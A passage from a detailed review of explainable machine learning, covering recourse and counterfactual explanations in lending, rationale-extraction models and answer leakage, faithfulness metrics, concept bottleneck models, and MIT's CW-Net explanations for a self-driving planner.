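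In another experiment, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data, as can happen when lenders have few young borrowers. The median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages. These figures rest on the assumption that moving by one percentile is equally hard for every feature. That is surely wrong for many people, but the gap is too wide for this assumption alone to explain.

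In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) asked how often SHAP's top features would help someone reapply successfully, because lenders often list such features in refusal letters. For each refused applicant in three public credit datasets, they worked out which permitted changes would lead to approval, and then checked SHAP's top four features. The figures below are percentages of refused applicants when the model is logistic regression.

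| Dataset | Changing one feature is enough | Only joint changes work | No route | SHAP lists no feature that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 |
| German Credit | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 |

On HELOC, no list of single features could have helped 59% of these people, so most of the 77.3% is due to the model, not SHAP. On German Credit, the problem is SHAP, because a single change would have reversed the decision for three-quarters of refused applicants, and SHAP's list didn't name that change for any of them. Dropping the features that nobody can change raised the share of useful lists to only 34.9%.

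Cheon and colleagues would instead rank features by responsiveness, the share of permitted changes to a feature that lead to approval. By design, their lists include only features that can lead to approval when changed alone, and on the HELOC credit dataset only 41% of refused applicants would get a list. For people with no route to approval, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators.

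Checking applicants one at a time can also miss people who have yet to apply. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search the whole space of possible applicants for regions where nobody has recourse. Their method works on linear models, takes seconds on real datasets and needs only the model and a description of who might apply. They cite a British model for allocating livers that was found to exclude young patients from transplants, however ill they were.

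### The assumptions behind both kinds of reason

US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that these reasons need not be counterfactuals, which describe the smallest change that would have led to approval. Official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or for all applicants, which shows where the applicant fell furthest short. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification for the decision and counterfactuals as practical guidance.

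The difference matters most when the decision depended on something the person can't change. A method that looks for easy changes may leave out age or race and lead people to believe that they could have changed the outcome. For a similar reason, it is a problem to withhold explanations from people who can do nothing to get approved, since they may have the best grounds for a complaint.

Both kinds of reason pick out a few features and omit the rest, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this works only under assumptions that people seldom check. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Suppose an applicant learns that they would have been approved if they earned $5,000 more. If they take a better-paid job, their length of employment drops to zero, and the model may reject them again. If they wait for a raise, their length of employment grows too, and a smaller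 raise might be enough. The letter mentions only income, so they can't know that changing jobs is a risk.

Another assumption is that the training data can show how much of a change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another. A year in a job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. The lender also doesn't know about the rest of the applicant's life, so it may advise staying in a job to build up length of employment when the applicant needs the health insurance that another job offers.

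The remaining assumptions are that the model stays the same, that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that the outcome is a plain yes or no. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes needed to get an expensive loan may differ from those needed to get a cheap one. In a research model trained on public data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who, if only their income changed, would be approved only by earning at least 581 less. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would reward a lower income.

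Better advice requires knowing more about the applicant, which intrudes further on their privacy. It also lets the lender choose advice that serves its own profits. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, gives the applicant some of that choice but may reveal enough for someone to copy the model. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, that lawmakers consider a duty to act in the applicant's interest, and that researchers study what people do with the explanations they get.

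Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that their method treats features as independent. They replied that an important use of counterfactuals is letting people check their data for mistakes, and that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. The reply is a good one for finding mistakes, since correcting a wrongly recorded income doesn't shorten anyone's employment, but it is much weaker for advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They would instead work out how each action affects other features, then recommend the smallest set of actions needed. This requires the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues doubted lenders could supply. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) still describes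 the independence assumption as one that rarely holds.

### When the applicant comes back

Suppose the refused applicant spends a year paying down the cards and returns with a score of 24. If the lender has meanwhile lowered its cutoff from 30 to 20, it refuses them again. If they had also waited for the late payment to drop off their record, they would have scored 0 and been accepted. Methods for robust recourse recommend changes like this, which go well past the current cutoff. Wachter and colleagues would put the burden on the lender instead, treating the counterfactual as a promise it must honour even if its new model would reject the applicant.

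Advice can stop working over time even if the model stays fixed. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) added trends, such as fluctuating incomes, to three datasets and simulated applicants who act late. On loan data, counterfactuals with a built-in safety margin worked in over 90% of cases at step 50 of the simulation but in only 13% to 17% at step 100. A method that forecasts the trend still worked in 72% of cases at step 100, against 39% for the best alternative, though its results varied greatly between runs. On the COMPAS data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and a method without a forecast did better at step 100, working in 87% of cases against 78%.

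Recommendations can also stop working because people follow them. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine an employer whose model favours programmers with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the employer advises rejected applicants to post more, many will use tools that post automatically, activity will stop indicating skill, and the retrained model will no longer use it. Advising them to get a master's degree is safer because the degree makes people better programmers. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome, which again requires knowing what those causes are. In their experiments, such advice stayed valid under a wide range of conditions.

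Retraining can produce any of several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) searches for a single action, within a fixed budget, that would get an applicant approved by all of these models, including models of different types. Sometimes no such action exists, because the budget is too small or because no applicant would be approved by every model. In his experiments, larger budgets generally helped, but requiring approval from more varied models could sharply reduce success.

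Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, question whether applicants should carry this burden at all. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they generated recommendations from one model, trained similarly accurate replacements on fresh data, and counted how many recommendations still worked. Recommendations that kept working more often tended to send people towards regions dense with approved cases, which usually reflect the majority's behaviour. On most datasets, they also came with a wider gap between demographic groups in the burden of recourse, a measure that combines the effort the changes require with how often the model rejects each group. These are correlations across methods and settings, but a theorem in the paper supports the link between robustness and regions where approvals dominate.

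Their remedy is for the lender to train several good models and deploy the one that honours the most past recommendations. If a recommendation has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen replacement, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a recommendation has a one-half chance of surviving under each of ten models, independently, the chance that it survives under at least one is 99.9%. That figure applies to a single applicant, whereas a lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing among ten models raised the share of recommendations that survived, though not always to 100%. The gain was largest where about half had survived before. Two models may preserve the recommendations of equal numbers of applicants but not the same applicants, and Ganesh and colleagues leave open how a lender should choose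 between them.

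## Extracts from the input that the model decides from

Feature attributions and counterfactuals describe a model that already exists. A rationale model is built to show part of the input as its explanation and to decide only from that part. The 2016 MIT method of Lei et al. trains such a model without anyone having to mark the right phrases in the training data.

### How the model learns to select words

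The model consists of two neural networks. The first, here called the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. The second, the predictor, makes the prediction from the kept words alone. In the main experiment, the model reads a beer review and predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect, such as the beer's appearance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Let z(t) be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

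(predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ Σ z(t) + λ₂ Σ |z(t) − z(t−1)|

The squared term is large when the kept words are not enough to predict the rating. The λ₁ term counts the kept words. The λ₂ term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, and three scattered words cause six. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the settings Lei et al. used, the penalties total 0.0021 for the phrase and 0.0045 for the scattered words.

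Neural networks normally learn by following the slope of the loss as their parameters change slightly. That doesn't work directly here, because the selector either keeps a word or drops it, with nothing in between. The probabilities of the selections do change smoothly, and so does the expected loss, but calculating the expected loss exactly would mean adding up every possible selection. A review of 145 words, the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, more than 10⁴³. Lei et al. therefore draw a few selections at random from the selector's probabilities and estimate the slope from those:

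slope = average of [ loss(z) × ∂ log p(z) / ∂θ ]

Here p(z) is the probability of selection z, and θ are the selector's parameters. Moving θ down this slope makes low-loss selections more likely.

Learning from a few random draws is noisy. In the 2016 experiments, the early selections were poor and improved only after several passes through the data. To make learning faster and steadier, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reused the model with the Gumbel trick, which replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth approximation during training.

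### Beer reviews and pathology reports

Lei et al. used about 1.6 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict the appearance rating from comments about taste. To weaken this correlation, the researchers picked 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect whose ratings diverged more. They left out taste because its rating remained too closely tied to the overall rating.

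The test set was 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discussed. Precision is the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. All the methods selected similar amounts of text, 13% to 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's highest-weighted words | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
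| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These figures show that the selector finds the right topic, but not that it finds the reason for the rating, because any word in a sentence about appearance, even "the", counts as correct.

Lei et al. found that their model, which read only a small part of each review, came close to the accuracy of a network that read whole reviews. That network had a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to roughly half a star on the five-star scale. The loss of accuracy was easier to see when *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a study from IBM and MIT, turned the ratings into a choice between positive and negative. Lei et al.'s 2016 method got 82.1% of reviews right when it read 10% of the words, compared with 87.6% for a model that read everything.

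Dropping words can also improve a model's results. Lei et al. tested their method on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, using it to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Extracts containing about 12% of the words did slightly better than the full text (a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0), probably because the posts contain so much irrelevant detail. The short titles that users had written for their questions did better still, at 60.0.

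The medical experiment is less well documented. MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* described it in 2016 as unpublished work on thousands of pathology reports from breast biopsies. Slides from a thesis talk, Lei (2017), *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP*, give some results. The reports, each more than 1,000 words long, came from hospitals including Massachusetts General. The model classified each report by whether a given finding was present. Its F-score, which penalizes both missed findings and false alarms, was 98% for invasive ductal carcinoma, 97% for lobular carcinoma in situ and 84% for invasion of the lymphatic or blood vessels. Lei showed sample extracts but gave no precision for them and no comparison with a model that read whole reports. The scores therefore show that the model could classify reports from extracts, but not whether a pathologist would have picked the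 same passages.

### How a selection can give away the answer

The argument that these extracts are faithful is that the predictor receives nothing else, so nothing else can have influenced its prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call such models inherently faithful for this reason in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing rationales, and did not apply their own faithfulness tests to them.

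But the selector has access to the whole text, and the predictor can learn from which words it chose as well as from what they mean. Yu and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor then only has to learn which punctuation mark goes with which label. Its predictions would be accurate and the extracts as short as possible, but the extracts would not explain why a review was positive or negative. The loss function even encourages this, because selecting one punctuation mark gives a lower loss than selecting a phrase.

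The extract can look much more convincing than a comma. Suppose the invented lender refuses applicants only when they have both nearly full cards and a short credit history. Its selector checks for that combination. If it finds both, it reveals only the late-payment entry, and otherwise it reveals nothing. A predictor that refuses whenever it sees a late-payment entry, whatever the entry contains, will reproduce every decision. The refused applicant will be told that the decision rested on the late payment, which is a plausible reason but never affects this lender's decisions.

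Yu and colleagues looked for the problem in the 2016 method by training it on sentences about appearance, with strict limits on the length of the extracts. It tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown", and classified 76.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a model that read everything. Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the selector could have used some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". This evidence is only suggestive, because colour may be slightly related to how much a reviewer liked a beer's appearance. But it does show a weakness in the original test, which would have counted colour words as correct because they belong to sentences about appearance.

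Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector's loss gains the term

max(E − E′ + h, 0)

where E is the predictor's error, E′ is the third network's error and h is a margin. The term disappears only when the leftover words are less informative than the extract by at least that margin. A selector that picks a comma and leaves "pretty gross" behind now pays for it, because the third network can read "pretty gross".

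Yu and colleagues also tried a selector that predicts the label from the whole review before choosing words. Having that prediction makes it especially easy for the selector to encode the answer in the words it chooses. The extracts average about eight words throughout the table, and the figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

| Method | From the extract | From the leftover words |
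|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 method with third network | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that predicts first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector that predicts first, with third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector that predicts first is the clearest case of an encoded answer. Its extracts predicted the label nearly as accurately as the full text, which gave 87.1%, yet removing them from the reviews took out less useful information than removing random words did. Adding the third network largely corrected this but made little difference to the 2016 method. Even with the third network, the words left over by either method still predicted the label far better than chance. A selector could also include all the informative phrases and still add a comma as a code for the predictor.

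Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the problem is inherent in this kind of joint training. If the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and training penalizes longer selections, the best solution never selects more than one feature. They demonstrated this with L2X, a later method that also trains a selector and a predictor together. L2X identified 96.0% of handwritten digits when it could reveal only one of the 784 pixels in each picture. A separate model, trained on pictures with random pixels hidden, identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

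They also proved that joint training can hide a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. The best guide to a patient's risk may be a heart scan when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray when it is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the scan and the X-ray but show the doctor only the one it chose, so the doctor never learns that troponin mattered.

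Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. Given REAL-X's extracts from the digits, its own predictor was right 93.8% of the time and the separate model 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked extracts from four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether each showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. The 2016 text model was not tested, but its two networks are also trained together.

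Another way to prevent a code is to train the selector on extracts marked by people and train the predictor separately. DeYoung and colleagues tested this alongside their own version of the 2016 method. When trained without human-marked extracts, their version of the 2016 method selected essentially none of the words that people had marked in five of the seven datasets. The researchers report that training had broken down in two of those five. On a set of claims to be fact-checked, the method still predicted about as well as a version trained with human-marked extracts (F-scores of 0.718 and 0.719), so accurate predictions are no evidence of a sensible extract. Separate training raised the F-score to 0.877 and produced extracts much closer to the human ones. However, it predicted less accurately than joint training on film reviews, and the marking costs money.

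Models that decide from named concepts have a similar problem, known as leakage.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of faithfulness that have become standard. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its original answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the extract. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

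Suppose a model that has read a whole beer review is 90% confident that the review is negative. Sufficiency measures how far that confidence falls when the model reads only the extract, so a low score is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the model reads the review without the extract, so a high score is good.

| Extract | Confidence from extract alone | Confidence from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
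|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pretty gross" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| A comma | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both measures expose the comma here only because this model has not learned the code. A predictor trained with the selector might be 90% confident from the comma alone, which would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0.

The measures also apply to feature attributions if the highest-scoring words serve as the extract. DeYoung and colleagues found that extracts based on LIME were more comprehensive than those based on attention weights on all seven datasets, but the attention-based extracts agreed better with the words people had marked on five of them. The more plausible extracts were often less faithful, as measured by comprehensiveness.

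But a good result on these measures can be misleading. A model's confidence may fall simply because a text with words missing is unlike those it learned from. A developer can also exploit the difference between complete and incomplete texts, much as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether a text is complete and changes the model's behaviour only when it is not. On a set of yes/no questions, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's extracts from 0.09 to 0.73 without changing the model's accuracy. On a set of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of even randomly chosen extracts from 0.05 to 0.65.

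### Extracts from existing models and language models

Some recent work still uses extracts but drops the design meant to make them faithful, in which the model decides from the extract alone. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) takes a trained model and searches for a mask that hides most of the input while preserving the prediction. It aims for extracts that are faithful and also resemble those people would choose. The method avoids retraining the model and has no jointly trained selector that could encode the answer in its choice of extract. But the explanation is post hoc, because the model made its original decision from the whole input.

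A user can ask a language model for the extract directly. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had language models judge whether documents were relevant to a search query and highlight the relevant passages, with six worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B highlighted more than half of the document in 81% of cases on one collection and 70% on another. Highlighting this much inflates recall, the share of the truly relevant text that is highlighted, which reaches 100% if a model highlights everything. The 2016 loss function discourages this by penalizing every selected word, whereas a user writing a prompt can only ask for brevity. GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model, did better, and current models may well highlight more selectively.

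Better highlighting would not make the highlights faithful, because the language model has read the whole document and may have based its judgement on other passages. A user could restore part of the 2016 guarantee by giving only the highlighted passages to a second language model and using its answer as the decision. If the two models had not been trained together, they could not have developed a private code, but the first could still mislead the second by leaving out passages that supported a different answer.

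## Decisions made from named concepts

A phrase from a beer review is readable as it stands. A patch of pixels or a list of readings from a car's sensors usually isn't, because the reader still has to guess what the model recognised there. Koh and colleagues offered a way around this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of their model, g, reads the input x and gives a score to every concept on a list. Another part, f, computes the decision from those scores alone:

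decision = f(g(x))

A bird classifier that uses named concepts might score 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly" and "has pointed beak", and predict the species from those scores. In many versions the prediction is based on a weighted sum of the scores, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed. Someone who thinks the model has wrongly detected a yellow belly can set that score to zero and check whether the predicted species changes.

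Two years earlier at MIT, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed a forerunner in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). Their network also multiplies concept scores by weights and adds up the products, but it computes new weights for each input, and training discourages the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs. The network learns its own concepts, which have no names, so people have to infer what each one means from the examples that score highest on it. Koh and colleagues instead used data in which people had already labelled the concepts. Human experts still usually define the concepts in advance, according to MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026).

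A model that bases its decisions on the concept scores it displays can still mislead people, even though it seems to explain itself. A score may carry information that its name does not describe, or the most prominent concept may not be the one that influenced the decision.

### Leakage

A concept score is a number, and a number has room for more than a yes or a no. Suppose the invented lender builds a bottleneck with a single concept, "recent late payment", scored from 0 to 1. Since this lender refuses exactly the applicants with both full cards and a short history, training could settle on these scores:

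| Applicant | Score for "recent late payment" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, full cards and short history | 0.95 | Refused |
| Late payment, but not both of the others | 0.90 | Approved |
| No late payment, full cards and short history | 0.15 | Refused |
| No late payment, and not both of the others | 0.10 | Approved |

Every late payer scores above 0.5 and everyone else scores below it, so the concept would test as 100% accurate. But a final stage that can distinguish 0.95 from 0.90 and 0.15 from 0.10 can reproduce every decision from the extra 0.05, which has nothing to do with late payments. The refused applicant sees "recent late payment: 95%" and draws the wrong conclusion about the reason. This is called leakage. It resembles the private code between a selector and a predictor, but the code is in the decimals instead of the choice of words. It can arise without anyone intending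 it, because training rewards accurate decisions and the extra information makes them more accurate.

Leakage can be severe enough to make the concepts' names irrelevant. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with random words for concepts were about as accurate as models with sensible ones. A vision model summarises each picture as a list of n numbers before it decides, and a simple concept layer computes each concept's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. With n different concepts, the scores amount to n equations in n unknowns. The final stage can in effect solve these equations to recover the original numbers, then decide just as the model would have done without the concept layer. This can happen whatever the concepts are called, even if the concept layer is untrained. In practice,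 about half as many concepts as numbers can be enough.

The usual remedy is to let each decision draw on only a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues measure this with the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). In their models the final stage is a weighted sum, so the size of a concept's contribution to a class is

contribution(k) = |score(k) × weight(k)|

The NCC is the number of concepts, counted from the largest contribution down, needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 50, 20, 12, 8, 6 and 4, the top four reach 90% and the top five reach 96%, so the count is five. The concepts outside this count still make up a small part of each decision.

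Limiting a prediction to a few concepts doesn't help if the concept labels themselves reveal the species. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, saved money by deciding beforehand which concepts belonged to which bird species, then looking for each concept only in pictures of those species. A concept marked present only in pictures of cardinals is therefore a label for cardinals, whatever its name. When De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts, it came close to the unexplained model's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction.

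### Concepts taken from a trained model

A list drawn up in advance may also contain concepts that a model cannot use. Earlier methods used a language model to suggest concepts to help classify photographs of skin lesions, and the suggestions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano therefore begin with a vision model that already does the task well and look for the concepts it has learned. They call the result a Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM).

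The difficulty is that a single neuron in a vision model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that became popular through research on language models, tries to separate them. It converts a picture's n numbers, a, into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from h as closely as it can. Training makes the following small:

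average of [ Σ (a(i) − rebuilt a(i))² + λ Σ |h(j)| ]

The squared term penalises poor copies, and the λ term penalises non-zero entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each picture with only a few of them. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept. De Santis and colleagues limited h to four times the length of a and dropped rarely active entries if this barely affected the vision model's predictions.

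GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, then names each remaining entry. It receives ten pictures that strongly activate the entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of the inactive pictures closely resemble the active ones, which steers GPT-4.1 towards the detail that distinguishes them. The prompt forbids using class names as concepts, since "cardinal" would not explain why a bird was classified as a cardinal.

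De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they train a new concept layer instead of using the autoencoder's entries as the concept scores. To create the training labels, they have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in each of up to about 1,000 pictures per concept, shown in grids of 25. These pictures come from across the classes, to avoid the mistake that made VLG-CBM leak. A final stage learns to predict the class from a weighted sum of a few concept scores. Naming and labeling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts of ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures.

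The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each model classified correctly with an NCC of 5. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model, and DN-CBM takes them from CLIP, a general model that links pictures with text. The table uses a corrected version of VLG-CBM that checks every picture for every concept. Doing this on ImageNet would have taken about 300 days of processor time.

| Model | Birds (200 species) | Skin lesions (7 types) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
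|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without concepts | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1 | 64.6 | not run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM, better version | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

M-CBM loses 3 to 7 percentage points of performance in exchange for its explanations, compared with 8 to 15 for the next best concept model. Its loss is largest on skin lesions, and may be too large for medical use. Allowing the NCC to range from 5 to 30 reduces that loss to about 4 points, but the explanations are then longer and leak more information.

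On the bird pictures, M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when the NCC was between 3 and 5. From about 10 upwards, the two were similarly accurate, so the names contributed little to accuracy. Even with a short list, random words did far better than guessing, so an accuracy of 73.7% doesn't mean that the named concepts account for 73.7% of the birds. The lead over random words at the same NCC is a better guide to what the names contribute. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

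They also tested whether the concept layer recognises its concepts in new pictures. Given one bird picture with a concept and one without, M-CBM scored the right one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the corrected VLG-CBM. On skin lesions the figures were 81% and 73%, with M-CBM reaching only 67% on the worst tenth of its skin concepts. GPT-4.1 supplied the answers for both M-CBM's training and its test, so a high score shows that the layer has learned to match GPT-4.1's judgements, which may be wrong. For instance, some concepts for ordinary moles had names that referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting fell on the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it.

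M-CBM misclassified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, largely because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting the score for that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist who saw no such nests in the photograph would know which part of the explanation to reject, but not why the model had detected them, because the network that scores the concepts is as opaque as any other. A concept score can also rest on a shortcut, such as an instrument that tends to appear in pictures with that feature, and De Santis and colleagues know of no systematic way to detect this.

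An M-CBM is also a new model, so its explanations describe its own decisions rather than the original model's. It is less accurate than the original, so the two must sometimes disagree. If a hospital kept using the original and displayed the M-CBM's concepts beside it, those concepts would be a post hoc explanation, with the weakness that Rudin described.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) comes even closer to the accuracy of an unexplained model. Its method also uses a sparse autoencoder and a multimodal language model to find and name concepts, but it works with CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. The method approximates each picture's numbers with a weighted sum of the numbers for a few phrases, then classifies the picture from that sum alone. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% across 11 image datasets, compared with 87.4%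 for a classifier that used CLIP's numbers directly.

However, the method could hide a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. The language model is told to give low ratings to candidate concepts that describe the background, and the method discards the low-rated ones. This makes the explanations more sensible, but it would have removed "snow" from the list in the husky-and-wolf experiment. If the classifier still detected the snow through another concept's score, no explanation could mention it.

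### Concepts in a self-driving car

A person can usually check whether a concept is present in a photograph. CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, uses named concepts in a moving car, where the person at the wheel has only seconds to make sense of them. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, and a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describes the design.

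CW-Net modifies the car's planner, the software that decides where to drive next. The planner receives a description of the scene (the road, the other road users and the route) and generates several candidate paths. A neural network turns each combination of scene and path into a list of numbers, z(i). The network's last layer, R, converts each list into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do. The planner picks the path with the highest reward. It learned these rewards from 80 hours of expert human driving.

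CW-Net removes R and puts two layers in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns z(i) into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer, R′, computes the reward from those probabilities:

before: reward(i) = R(z(i))

after: reward(i) = R′(C(z(i)))

Training changes only the new layers. C is trained to match the labels for the type of situation in each scene, and R′ is trained to choose the same path as the original planner. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million labelled training examples. In simulated driving, the planners with and without CW-Net differed by less than 1% on every measure. The modified planner does the driving itself, rather than running beside the original as an imitation, so its explanations are about the system in use.

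CW-Net was much worse at recognising concepts than at driving. Kenny and colleagues' 2024 figures show an average precision of 23%, so when CW-Net flagged a concept, the label agreed less than a quarter of the time. Recall was 77%, so it caught most of the situations that carried the label. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still contain classification errors. MIT AeroAstro's article, however, describes the recognition as accurate in a wide range of settings.

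A false alarm can still be a faithful explanation. If the planner brakes because it has wrongly recognised a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains why it braked, and the driver needs to know that. But low precision makes the display harder to use, since the driver will often see concepts that do not match the road and has to decide each time whether they matter.

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car. A screen showed the concept probabilities, and an experienced safety driver could take over. Three situations stood out.

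In one test, the car kept stopping just before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver steered away from them and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car moved off. This supports the on-screen explanation, although steering away also changed the car's position relative to the zone. The test used a variant of CW-Net's architecture, so it is less direct evidence about the design described above.

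In another case, the car regularly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speeds and probabilities, which rules out the cone as the cause. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle. That is likely, but the test does not establish it. A more direct check would have been to force that probability down inside the planner and see whether the car still stopped. CW-Net also could not identify what in the scene had looked like a stopped vehicle.

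The cyclist case matters most for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time and appeared to be working, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and was choosing paths that would have hit them. A separate, rule-based safety system had overruled the planner each time.

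The driver could not have learned all this from the low probability alone, because a poor concept classifier would have produced the same reading. But the low reading gave the driver a reason for doubt that the car's behaviour did not. The case also shows a limit on what CW-Net can explain. The planner's choice is based on the concepts, but something else may determine what the car actually does, and here the stop had nothing to do with any concept on the screen.

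To see whether other people would draw the same lessons, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and a control group saw a generic one. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 without, a large difference of 1.58 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen situations in which the display pointed away from a known mistake, so the result doesn't show what people would do when the display itself was misleading. With a precision of 23%, that is a practical concern.

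The *Nature* version reports further studies that asked people to predict what the car would do. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed answers from 99 people and compared the concepts with a display of speed and steering, using recordings of a human driving on public roads. MIT AeroAstro reports that the explanations significantly improved predictions, but nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown adds that the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested on one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

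### Whether the displayed concept caused the decision

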